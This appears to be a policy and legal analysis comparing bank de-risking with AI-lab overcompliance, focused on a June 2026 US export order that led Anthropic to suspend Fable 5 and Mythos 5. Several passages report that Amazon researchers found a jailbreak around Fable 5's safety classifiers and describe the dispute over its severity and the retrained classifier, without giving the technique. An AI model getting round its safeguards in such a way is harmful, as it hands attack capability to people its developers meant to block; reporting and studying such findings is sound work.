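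Banks that were cut off gave a similar mixture of reasons. Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 local banks in 28 economies in 2019. The most common explanation, at 37%, was that the business did not justify the cost of additional checks. Another 32% cited stricter enforcement of rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3% cited lower demand from their customers. Both leading answers involve the rules, although these banks were guessing at other banks' motives and had a reason to prefer explanations that did not reflect badly on themselves.

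A hypothetical example shows how the two causes combine. A correspondent bank earns $50,000 a year from a small Pacific bank's account and spends $30,000 checking its payments, for a profit of $20,000. Regulators then tighten enforcement. The checks now cost $45,000 a year, and the correspondent expects to pay an average of $10,000 a year in penalties for mistakes. The account would now lose $5,000 a year, so the correspondent closes it. It would have kept the account without the stricter enforcement, so the closure is overcompliance even though the correspondent's managers talked only about profit. An account that brought in $500,000 would still have been profitable after the same change.

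Verdier lists further causes that would apply even if checks cost little. A bank may drop a Russian client that is not under sanctions because it expects the government to sanction the client soon. A multinational may follow the strictest of several countries' rules everywhere. More than 1,200 companies reduced or ended their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to one prominent list, and Verdier thinks that many did so largely to protect their reputations. According to Smith and Poplin, the US government had not foreseen how far companies would go beyond the law. Gordon (2025) puts more weight on the rules, arguing that ambiguity combined with heavy enforcement leads companies to avoid risk by doing more than the law requires.

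Verdier also warns against treating money-laundering rules and sanctions as the same problem. Nobody gains when a bank blocks an innocent payment to prevent money laundering. But sanctions often aim to weaken a whole economy, so a bank that drops Russian companies that aren't on the sanctions list may further that aim. An export control meant to keep a dangerous AI model away from attackers is more like the money-laundering rules, because cutting off a harmless user, such as a schoolteacher in Lisbon, does nothing to stop an attacker.

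### Exemptions, general licences and comfort letters

Governments have tried to get banks to take back lawful customers by giving the banks more legal certainty. A humanitarian exemption excludes certain transactions, such as food donations, from the sanctions. A general licence is a published permission that anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying. In a comfort letter, officials tell a particular bank that a transaction it has described is lawful or that they will not punish the bank for it.

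Exemptions alone have often failed to restore service. Verdier, citing the European Banking Authority, reports that banks often refuse payments that humanitarian exemptions allow. Suppliers can be just as cautious. Völkerrechtsblog's *How (Over)Compliance by Private Actors Can Violate the Right to Health* (2023) describes Iranian patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, who could not get vital medicine because companies feared American fines.

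The Treasury's OFAC tried to fix this in December 2022 with new general licences for humanitarian work across its sanctions programmes. It also gave banks something close to a safe harbour by telling them they could rely on information they already had in the ordinary course of business, unless they knew or had reason to know that a payment fell outside the licence. A few months later, Verdier expected these changes to help only a little, because a licence permits a payment without requiring any bank to make it, and many humanitarian payments are too small to cover even moderate checking costs. CPMI's annual figures end with 2022, so they cannot be used to test this prediction.

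In the Pacific bank example, a comfort letter that removes the expected penalty of $10,000 would make the account earn $5,000 again, so the correspondent should reopen it. But if the checks cost $60,000, the letter would not be enough, because the account would lose money even without legal risk. The correspondent would then need cheaper checks, a higher fee or a subsidy. Verdier suggests that governments consider subsidising checks on humanitarian payments.

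Finland's financial regulator (FIN-FSA) reviewed de-risking in 2022 and 2023 and made recommendations to banks. In a third review, covering ten banks, FIN-FSA (2025) found that they mostly followed those recommendations but were rejecting a growing share of companies that applied for accounts, around 11% in 2024. The guidance did not reverse the trend, though the rate might have risen faster without it, and some of those companies may have deserved rejection.

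Banks sometimes add correspondent links in risky places when business grows. The number of these links in Central Asia rose 14% in 2022 after falling in nearly every year since 2011. This may reflect trade that moved through the region after Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia. If so, banks returned for the prospect of revenue while the legal risk was rising.

The hardest cases are customers whom almost every bank has dropped. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* reports that nearly all American banks came to refuse Somali-American money transmitters, which send migrants' earnings to relatives in Somalia. Telling each bank to judge its customers individually does not help if every bank still refuses them. The article argues that the government needs new ways to share the risk with banks.

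### Payments outside the supervised system

Officials often warn that de-risking pushes money into unsupervised channels. Rosenberg said it "drives financial activity out of the regulated financial system". According to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (which shares the initials BIS with the export control bureau) warned that banks' retreat could push people into "unregulated channels".

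The mechanism is plausible, since a migrant whose money transmitter has closed still has relatives who need the money, and may give cash to an informal broker instead. But neither warning includes an estimate of how much money moved this way. This would be hard to estimate because informal brokers do not send SWIFT messages, and a fall in recorded transfers could mean either that people used brokers or that they sent less.

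Borchert and colleagues measured a shift within the supervised system. The share of correspondents that were banks in the United States and Germany fell from 73% in 2013 to 60% in 2019. Banks elsewhere filled only part of the gap, and payments took longer and more expensive routes. Local banks that kept their access paid 35% more for it on average in 2019 than in 2017.

### How well the comparison fits AI labs

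AI labs have no history of large fines. No order like the one of June 2026 had been issued before, so no lab could have seen a competitor fined for violating one. Applied Materials paid $252 million over chip equipment, about one thirty-sixth of BNP Paribas's penalty. If fines were the main cause of caution, labs should have been less cautious than banks.

However, the banks were reacting to another company's punishment, while Anthropic had received a letter that named its own models. A direct order can cause immediate caution even without past fines. The closest legal precedent for a lab is also more worrying than the BNP Paribas case. The Commerce Department fined FedEx for carrying controlled items to prohibited destinations, although FedEx said it could not know what was in the millions of packages it handled each day. Verdier recounts that a federal appeals court accepted in 2022 that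 a company can be liable for aiding an export violation without knowing about it. A lab that handles millions of conversations might see itself in the same position.

Banks can identify customers more easily than labs can, because they already hold identity documents for their account holders. A correspondent bank is more like a lab that sells through a cloud platform and never deals with the final user. Over time the advantage may shift to the lab, because it can check a passport once to establish whether a user is a US citizen, while a bank must keep judging whether a series of payments is money laundering.

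The customers that banks dropped were usually worth little to them. Treasury's strategy highlighted small money-transfer businesses, charities working in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that sent few payments. A lab that shuts down a leading model loses all its customers, including the most valuable, so it has a much stronger reason to restore access. The bank evidence is therefore a poor guide to how long a complete shutdown would last, but it is more useful for predicting what might happen afterward. If a lab restored access but required expensive customer checks, a large American company would probably return quickly, while the lab might decide that a charity in Nairobi with a $20 subscription was not worth the cost of checking.

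Duration is the weakest part of the analogy. Banks cut correspondent links every year for more than a decade, while the June controls lasted less than three weeks. In the 2023 study, exporters' revenue did not fall by a statistically significant amount until the second year after the loss. A 50% fall in exports is therefore a poor estimate of the effect on firms that went without one AI model for part of a month. The figures would be more relevant to a control that lasted for years, or to repeated short controls that made foreign firms unwilling to build their products on American models.

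Finally, a bank that lost its correspondent often struggled to find another, because only a few large banks offered the service and all of them faced the same American prosecutors. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to another of Anthropic's models or to another company's the same day, which should make the harm to each customer smaller than in banking. Customers can also leave more easily for providers with fewer safeguards, since they can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, while an exporter cannot build its own payment network. An order that covered every American lab would make the two cases more similar, because customers who wanted a hosted model of similar quality would have few alternatives.

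## The record of Anthropic's worldwide suspension in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was open to the general public and ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it only to a small group of customers who already had an earlier version (AWS, 2026).

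That earlier version had already caused trouble with the government. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off the company's access without needing the threat.

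Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a seller of its models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up almost by accident, on a call Jassy had scheduled for something else. But in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

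### Friday 12 June

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said officials cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls that day with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and other officials. According to Politico, he asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

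The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 p.m. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to a Reuters report published in the newspaper Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

That afternoon, officials asked Anthropic by phone to take both models offline, which would have cut off all users. The letter that followed restricted only exports and access by foreign nationals, and CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it did not order a general public shutdown. Anthropic still shut both models down for everyone, as officials had first asked.

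In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it suspended access worldwide because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its statement on the night of the shutdown was less precise, calling the shutdown the "net effect" of the order without explaining why Americans had lost access too. Journalists also struggled to say who had made the decision. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) wrote both that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely and that the government's requirements "caused" it to do so.

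### Cloud providers and resellers

Many customers used Fable 5 through other companies, and those companies cut access the same evening. AWS posted its notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), about four hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the notice, which the monitoring service IsDown copied in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS could not have complied just by leaving its American regions running, because a region is where the computers are, regardless of the user's nationality.

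GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and told customers it was following Anthropic's announcement. Many of those customers were companies whose administrators had switched the model on a day or two earlier. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry must have lost Fable 5 as well, since Anthropic promised on 30 June to re-enable it there and on AWS as quickly as possible.

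These cuts are weak evidence of how cautious resellers are. Based on the economic models, a reseller with thin margins would probably withdraw before the lab did, but AWS acted at Anthropic's request and GitHub acted after Anthropic's announcement. Neither had to decide for itself whether serving Americans was worth the legal risk. The extra users who lost access through AWS should be counted among those Anthropic cut off.

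Under the models, resellers would also be expected to come back later than the lab, but AWS did not. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a developer at the Japanese company Classmethod already trying the restored model on AWS at 2:50 a.m. Eastern on 1 July, the day of the return. This is a weak test because Commerce had withdrawn the whole order by then, so AWS had no remaining legal risk. A partial reopening, with Americans allowed and foreigners still barred, would have been a better test.

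### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to discipline AI companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He said they were, and supported his answer by saying that Anthropic had refused to pull back the model and was under export controls within two hours.

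Anthropic's side denies that the company refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The evidence that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model is much stronger than the evidence that it refused to fix it. Both sides agree that officials asked for a takedown before the letter arrived, and the model stayed up. Even in the mildest account, in which Amodei only asked for time, Anthropic did not do what officials wanted.

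Whether Anthropic refused a fix depends on what officials offered. Anthropic needed days or weeks to train and test the safeguard it eventually added, so it could satisfy the government within the 90-minute deadline only by switching the models off. However, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that the bypass was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. If that is accurate, a longer deadline might not have helped that afternoon. But Anthropic did not hold that position for long. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and at the Commerce Department on Monday.

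The timing helps somewhat in judging the conflicting accounts. Michael's two-hour figure can be right only if the refusal he meant came after about 3:20 p.m., well past the original deadline. That is possible, since there were three calls. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early on Friday, which is harder to reconcile with a first call at 1 p.m. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in who gets blamed, so details that only one side reports should carry little weight.

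The two sides also disagree about the release itself. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable 5. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had made the weaker claim that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object. The president's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing before release and deliberately avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), so there was no formal approval to obtain.

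Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the bypass. If the suspicion did drive the decision, repairing Fable 5's safeguards that afternoon would not have resolved all of the government's concerns. According to S&P Global, BIS Under Secretary Kessler gave Congress a more general explanation in July, saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model's spread.

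### The seriousness of the bypass

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. It had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too.

At the end of June, after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic published a fuller comparison of Fable 5 with other models. Many weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5.

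These results weaken the case for the order. Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might use the models, but if the results are right, a Chinese service could have got everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. A larger limitation is that the comparison covers only what Amazon's report contained, so it cannot show what else a determined user might have extracted by the same route.

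Officials feared that someone could unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that did so. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that works for a wide range of dangerous requests, and that Amazon's technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with it. She is an independent expert, although Anthropic showed her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

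Outsiders can check Anthropic's argument about the report, but they would need the government's technical evaluations to check its argument about the wider risk. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for its technical evaluations, its review process and its criteria for restoring access (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

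The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI safety institute, tested the original and improved safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". When members of Congress asked Kessler who had assessed the risk, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic's and Kessler's statements are compatible, because a very capable model may be dangerous even with strong safeguards. But if Anthropic has reported CAISI's view correctly, the charge of "recklessness" that a senior official made to Fox Business looks overstated, at least as a description of how the company built Fable 5.

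### The terms of the return

The first round of talks in Washington ended in an impasse on Tuesday 16 June, and both models were still offline on the evening of 18 June. That day one of Anthropic's managing directors told reporters in Seoul that the company was "very confident" of restoring them "in the coming days", but doing so took almost two more weeks.

Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in Annex A. There were more than 100, all American, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission extended to "their foreign national employees" and to Anthropic's own. A bank named in the annex could therefore give an Indian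 engineer in its security team access to the model without a licence, and Anthropic did not need to know the engineer's nationality.

The letter left Fable 5 under export controls. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use the more dangerous version of the model without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. This was because the government was approving trusted users rather than safe products. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of those users "at any time", according to Axios.

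On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (the risk that the models would reach forbidden users). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A small group of approved customers |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 listed US organisations, including their foreign staff |
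| From 1 July | General public worldwide | The listed US organisations, with others to follow |

To restore access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. This made the restored model slightly less useful to customers than it was before the suspension.

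The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them see its reports on attackers before publication.
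- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security across the industry.

Not all of these steps were concessions. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and says the list combines existing work with new proposals. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would help the company as much as the government by making it harder to treat a minor finding as an emergency. It is unclear which of these steps persuaded Lutnick. Fox Business asked Commerce and Anthropic for comment and got no immediate answer.

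None of the published terms concerned nationality. On the night of the order, Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported. Instead, Fable 5 returned to users everywhere, and Anthropic announced no such check. The government had imposed a rule about who could use the model and lifted it after changes to the model's safeguards and to official testing. This suggests that officials used the nationality rule mainly as leverage, which fits Michael's later defence of export controls as a way to discipline companies. A more charitable reading is also possible, because stronger safeguards reduce what a foreign intelligence service could get out of Fable 5 and so bear on the risk that Lutnick named.

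### Why Anthropic cut off Americans

The order of events on 12 June is unusually good evidence of motive. By 2:30 p.m. officials had demanded a takedown, but Anthropic left Fable 5 running. The letter then arrived, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut the model down for everyone. The company still thought the bypass was minor and had the same commercial interest in keeping customers. Safety and revenue therefore do not explain the shutdown, nor does a wish to please officials, which had not been enough to persuade Amodei in the early afternoon.

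Americans in the United States probably lost access to Fable 5 because of legal risk, although the order did not restrict them. That is overcompliance, but Anthropic had no notice and no reliable way to check nationality, so it may have had no reasonable alternative that evening.

That defence weakens with time. In its account of the following weeks, Anthropic describes meetings, tests and a new classifier, but does not mention applying for a licence or trying to build nationality checks. The most likely explanation, which the example of the lab with a million accounts suggests, is that the company expected the order to end soon. Its confident remarks in Seoul on 18 June support this.

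Anthropic knew far more about Mythos 5's customers, a limited set of organisations it had chosen itself, than about its $20 subscribers. It could perhaps have asked the American organisations to keep their foreign staff off the model and left it on for everyone else. It is unknown whether any of them could have done this at a few hours' notice. Keeping Mythos 5 running would also have meant defying officials, who had asked that day for both versions to come down, and Mythos 5 was the one with fewer safeguards.

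Commerce stopped requiring a licence for Mythos 5 on 30 June, but Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government on wider access for domestic and international partners. The company had always limited Mythos for safety reasons, so this continued caution is not clearly overcompliance. But a lab in its position has reasons to defer to officials that go beyond any one order. In its October stock market filing, Anthropic warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

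Nobody can yet quantify the overcompliance. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure does not separate Americans from foreigners, or people who used the model in its first four days from people who only had access to it. An estimate would require account records that only Anthropic and its resellers hold.

The case also cannot show how another lab would have behaved. Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denies that the dispute influenced the export order, but it may well have led Anthropic to expect less leniency if its screening let foreigners through. A lab on better terms with officials might have kept its American business customers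 online and trusted BIS to forgive some errors, or it might have avoided an order altogether. On 26 June, the day Lutnick's second letter went out, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

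## Legal analysis of what the June 2026 order required

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of either model, as well as for deemed exports and deemed re-exports, according to the text in News Times.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains the legal meaning of each of these terms clause by clause. An export means sending or taking the model out of the United States, and a re-export means sending it from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) takes place within a single foreign country, so the term does not cover transfers within the United States. A deemed export means releasing the model to a foreign person inside the United States.

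None of these terms plainly describes a customer typing a question into a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown still reads the letter as treating remote access as a controlled release, and Lutnick almost certainly meant it that way. According to a reporter's post in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei told Lutnick that day, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point."

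### The two legal authorities

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. The regulation, § 744.22(b), allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus those in two country groups that include Iran and North Korea.

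The regulation defines a "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as work on weapons and other listed military items in support of a military intelligence body. Looking for flaws in ordinary software might not qualify. But the regulation also appears to cover any item meant for a military-intelligence organisation, such as Russia's GRU, "wherever located". Commerce may therefore have needed to show only a serious risk that the GRU would use Fable 5 for any purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a finding of such a risk a factual basis.

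The phrase "wherever located" also gives some support to a worldwide order, since a GRU officer might work from Paris or through a front company in Dubai. But the power covers "specific" exports, and Lutnick applied it to every export of two products to every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls that breadth "without precedent".

The statute, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, gives the government less support. As FindLaw reproduces it, the Commerce Secretary can impose interim controls on emerging technology, including "by informing a person that a license is required for export", so an is-informed letter is a permitted method. However, the power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several departments identify the technology together, consider how far other countries have developed it, and hold a notice and comment period. If no one had put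 models like Fable 5 through that process, the statute does not seem to authorise the order. The government could reply that interim controls are useful only if they can come before a slow process ends, but the text allows them only for technology that officials have already identified.

BIS Under Secretary Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global reported. His position is strong under § 744.22, which lets BIS notify a company directly and does not mention other departments, but weak under section 4817, which requires other departments to help identify the technology before BIS sends a letter.

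The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June had already raised this problem in their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They cited the wrong paragraph for the notice requirement, but the requirement exists. Their twelve questions also covered the following points:

- what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk;
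- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities;
- whether officials had first asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily;
- who in the administration could restore access;
- whether other AI developers had received or would receive similar letters.

They asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing advanced models. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in the president's June executive order. A lab that hears this may submit to testing or restrict a release without being ordered to.

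Commentators have mostly overlooked another limit in section 4817. Subsection (b)(4) bars the Secretary from using section 4817 on anything described in section 1702(b), the part of the sanctions statute that protects "informational materials." Harvard Law Review, for example, describes this protection as something sanctions law has and the export regulations lack. Whether a model or its replies are informational materials is unsettled. If they are, Lutnick could not rely on section 4817 and would have to defend the order under § 744.22 alone.

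Neither authority that Lutnick cited in the published letter depends on classification 4E091, the entry for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. This contradicts some reports that the order rested on that entry.

### Whether a prompt and reply are an export

Suppose a customer in Lyon asks Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to check a spreadsheet formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Only the reply leaves the country, because the model's weights stay in Virginia. If the server were in Frankfurt, sending the weights there would have been an export, but answering the customer's question would not send another copy anywhere.

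The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued three advisory opinions on similar cases. BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider need not ask about customers' nationality. In a 2011 opinion, summarised in Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS concluded that having foreign staff maintain cloud servers is not a deemed export of customers' files, though giving those staff other controlled technology could still be a deemed export. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that no software is exported when a foreign customer uses a program online without downloading it.

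BIS still listed the 2009 and 2011 opinions in August 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic had ended. According to Mayer Brown, companies have widely relied on all three.

The opinions help Anthropic's customers but do not settle their case. In the 2009 opinion, customers supplied their own data and the provider could not see what they ran, whereas Anthropic supplies the model, which produces new output. The 2014 opinion contains a caveat that "there may be export of technology in this context". If Fable 5 sent a user in Lyon the design of a controlled cyber weapon, the reply might be an export even though the model never moved, but a reply containing a spreadsheet formula would not be.

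The government's position is weaker for a foreign customer inside the United States, such as the Brazilian engineer in Seattle. Nothing crosses a border, so the government must rely on a deemed export, which requires a release of "technology" or source code, "but not object code". Programmers write and read source code, while computers run object code. The engineer receives neither kind of code when she asks Fable 5 a question. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because the underlying technology stays hidden. If using a model is not a release, Commerce had no power to restrict her.

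Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights are in a different position because, according to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. Weights could arguably be excluded as object code, since people cannot read them and computers run them, but that exclusion applies only inside the United States, so sending object code to Lyon is still an ordinary export.

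The export regulations also exempt published software, which Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out" for Anthropic, but this is probably the company's weakest argument. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 as a service, but nobody could download it, so Anthropic had not published the software itself. A developer of open-weight models would have a better claim. In a 2011 rule on encryption, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a company does not violate the EAR by posting mass-market encryption software for free, anonymous download, wherever the downloader lives. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a lab could avoid the controls by releasing its model the same way, even though it could then no longer choose who used it.

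### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill Congress has considered, would answer much of this question. It would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of an item over a network if the Secretary found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The user would only have to be in a different location from the item, so the bill would cover both the customer in Lyon and the engineer in Seattle.

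The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, so it was not law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. The inference is reasonable, but a court might give it little weight, because one chamber's opinion in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law does not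 "explicitly" cover remote access. The speakers were also concerned mainly with Chinese companies renting American chips, not with people asking a chatbot questions.

### The government's best case

The government has a stronger argument if it focuses on the models' replies, which do leave the country. Rozenshtein explains that the EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A working exploit sent to St Petersburg might fit that definition, and the user would clearly have received it. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular replies, and never identified the controlled items that the replies would help someone build. It also argues that replies nobody has requested yet are only potential technology.

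This theory justifies blocking harmless replies along with attack code only if Anthropic cannot reliably separate the two, so the case for a complete foreign ban depends on how badly the filters failed. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that the government ran its own tests after Amazon's warning. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the filters failed badly enough to justify the ban.

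The government could also base an argument on distillation. A Chinese lab that trains its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers may obtain much of what it would gain from the weights, a risk Anthropic itself has often warned about. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. That reply applies to a foreign user in Seattle but not to a user in Lyon, because the exclusion does not cover shipments abroad. A more practical objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so limits on each account's use would address it more directly than a ban on a customer who asks three questions a day.

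The strongest argument for haste is that nobody can recall a dangerous capability once it has spread. Loveless, an export lawyer, writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the cautious course is to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two tests that officials might apply. Under the first, they would ask whether a model gives an adversary anything it could not get elsewhere. Under the second, they would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if the same ability is available elsewhere. The first test favoured Anthropic, since weaker public models found the same flaws. The second favoured the government and is easier to administer, because officials do not have to keep track of every model in the world. But it would also justify a letter to every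 leading lab, since nearly every advanced model has some sensitive ability.

Prevention also helps explain why the order was worldwide. A Russian spy can connect through a server in France, so blocking Russian addresses would not stop him. But he can also claim to be American, so a ban on foreign persons would not stop him unless Anthropic could check that claim. The argument therefore supports a short emergency pause better than an open-ended licence requirement for everyone from Canadian programmers to Britain's AI safety institute.

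### Narrower responses open to Anthropic

Anthropic could have accepted the government's reading and still looked for ways to serve some customers. The delays for the first three responses below are rough estimates.

| Response | Legal exposure on the government's reading | Delay | Who keeps access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block by location | High, since foreign persons in the US remain | Hours | Everyone who appears to be in the US |
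| Signed declarations | Moderate to high, since some users will lie | Days | People who declare US status |
| Verified US organisations only | Low, if employers exclude foreign staff | Days to weeks | Eligible staff at those organisations |
| Licence application | None from applying | Weeks or longer | Nobody new until BIS agrees |
| Request for clarification | None from asking | Hours by phone, weeks or months in writing | Nobody new until BIS answers |
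| Lawsuit | None from suing, if the company obeys meanwhile | Days to months | Nobody new until a judge acts |

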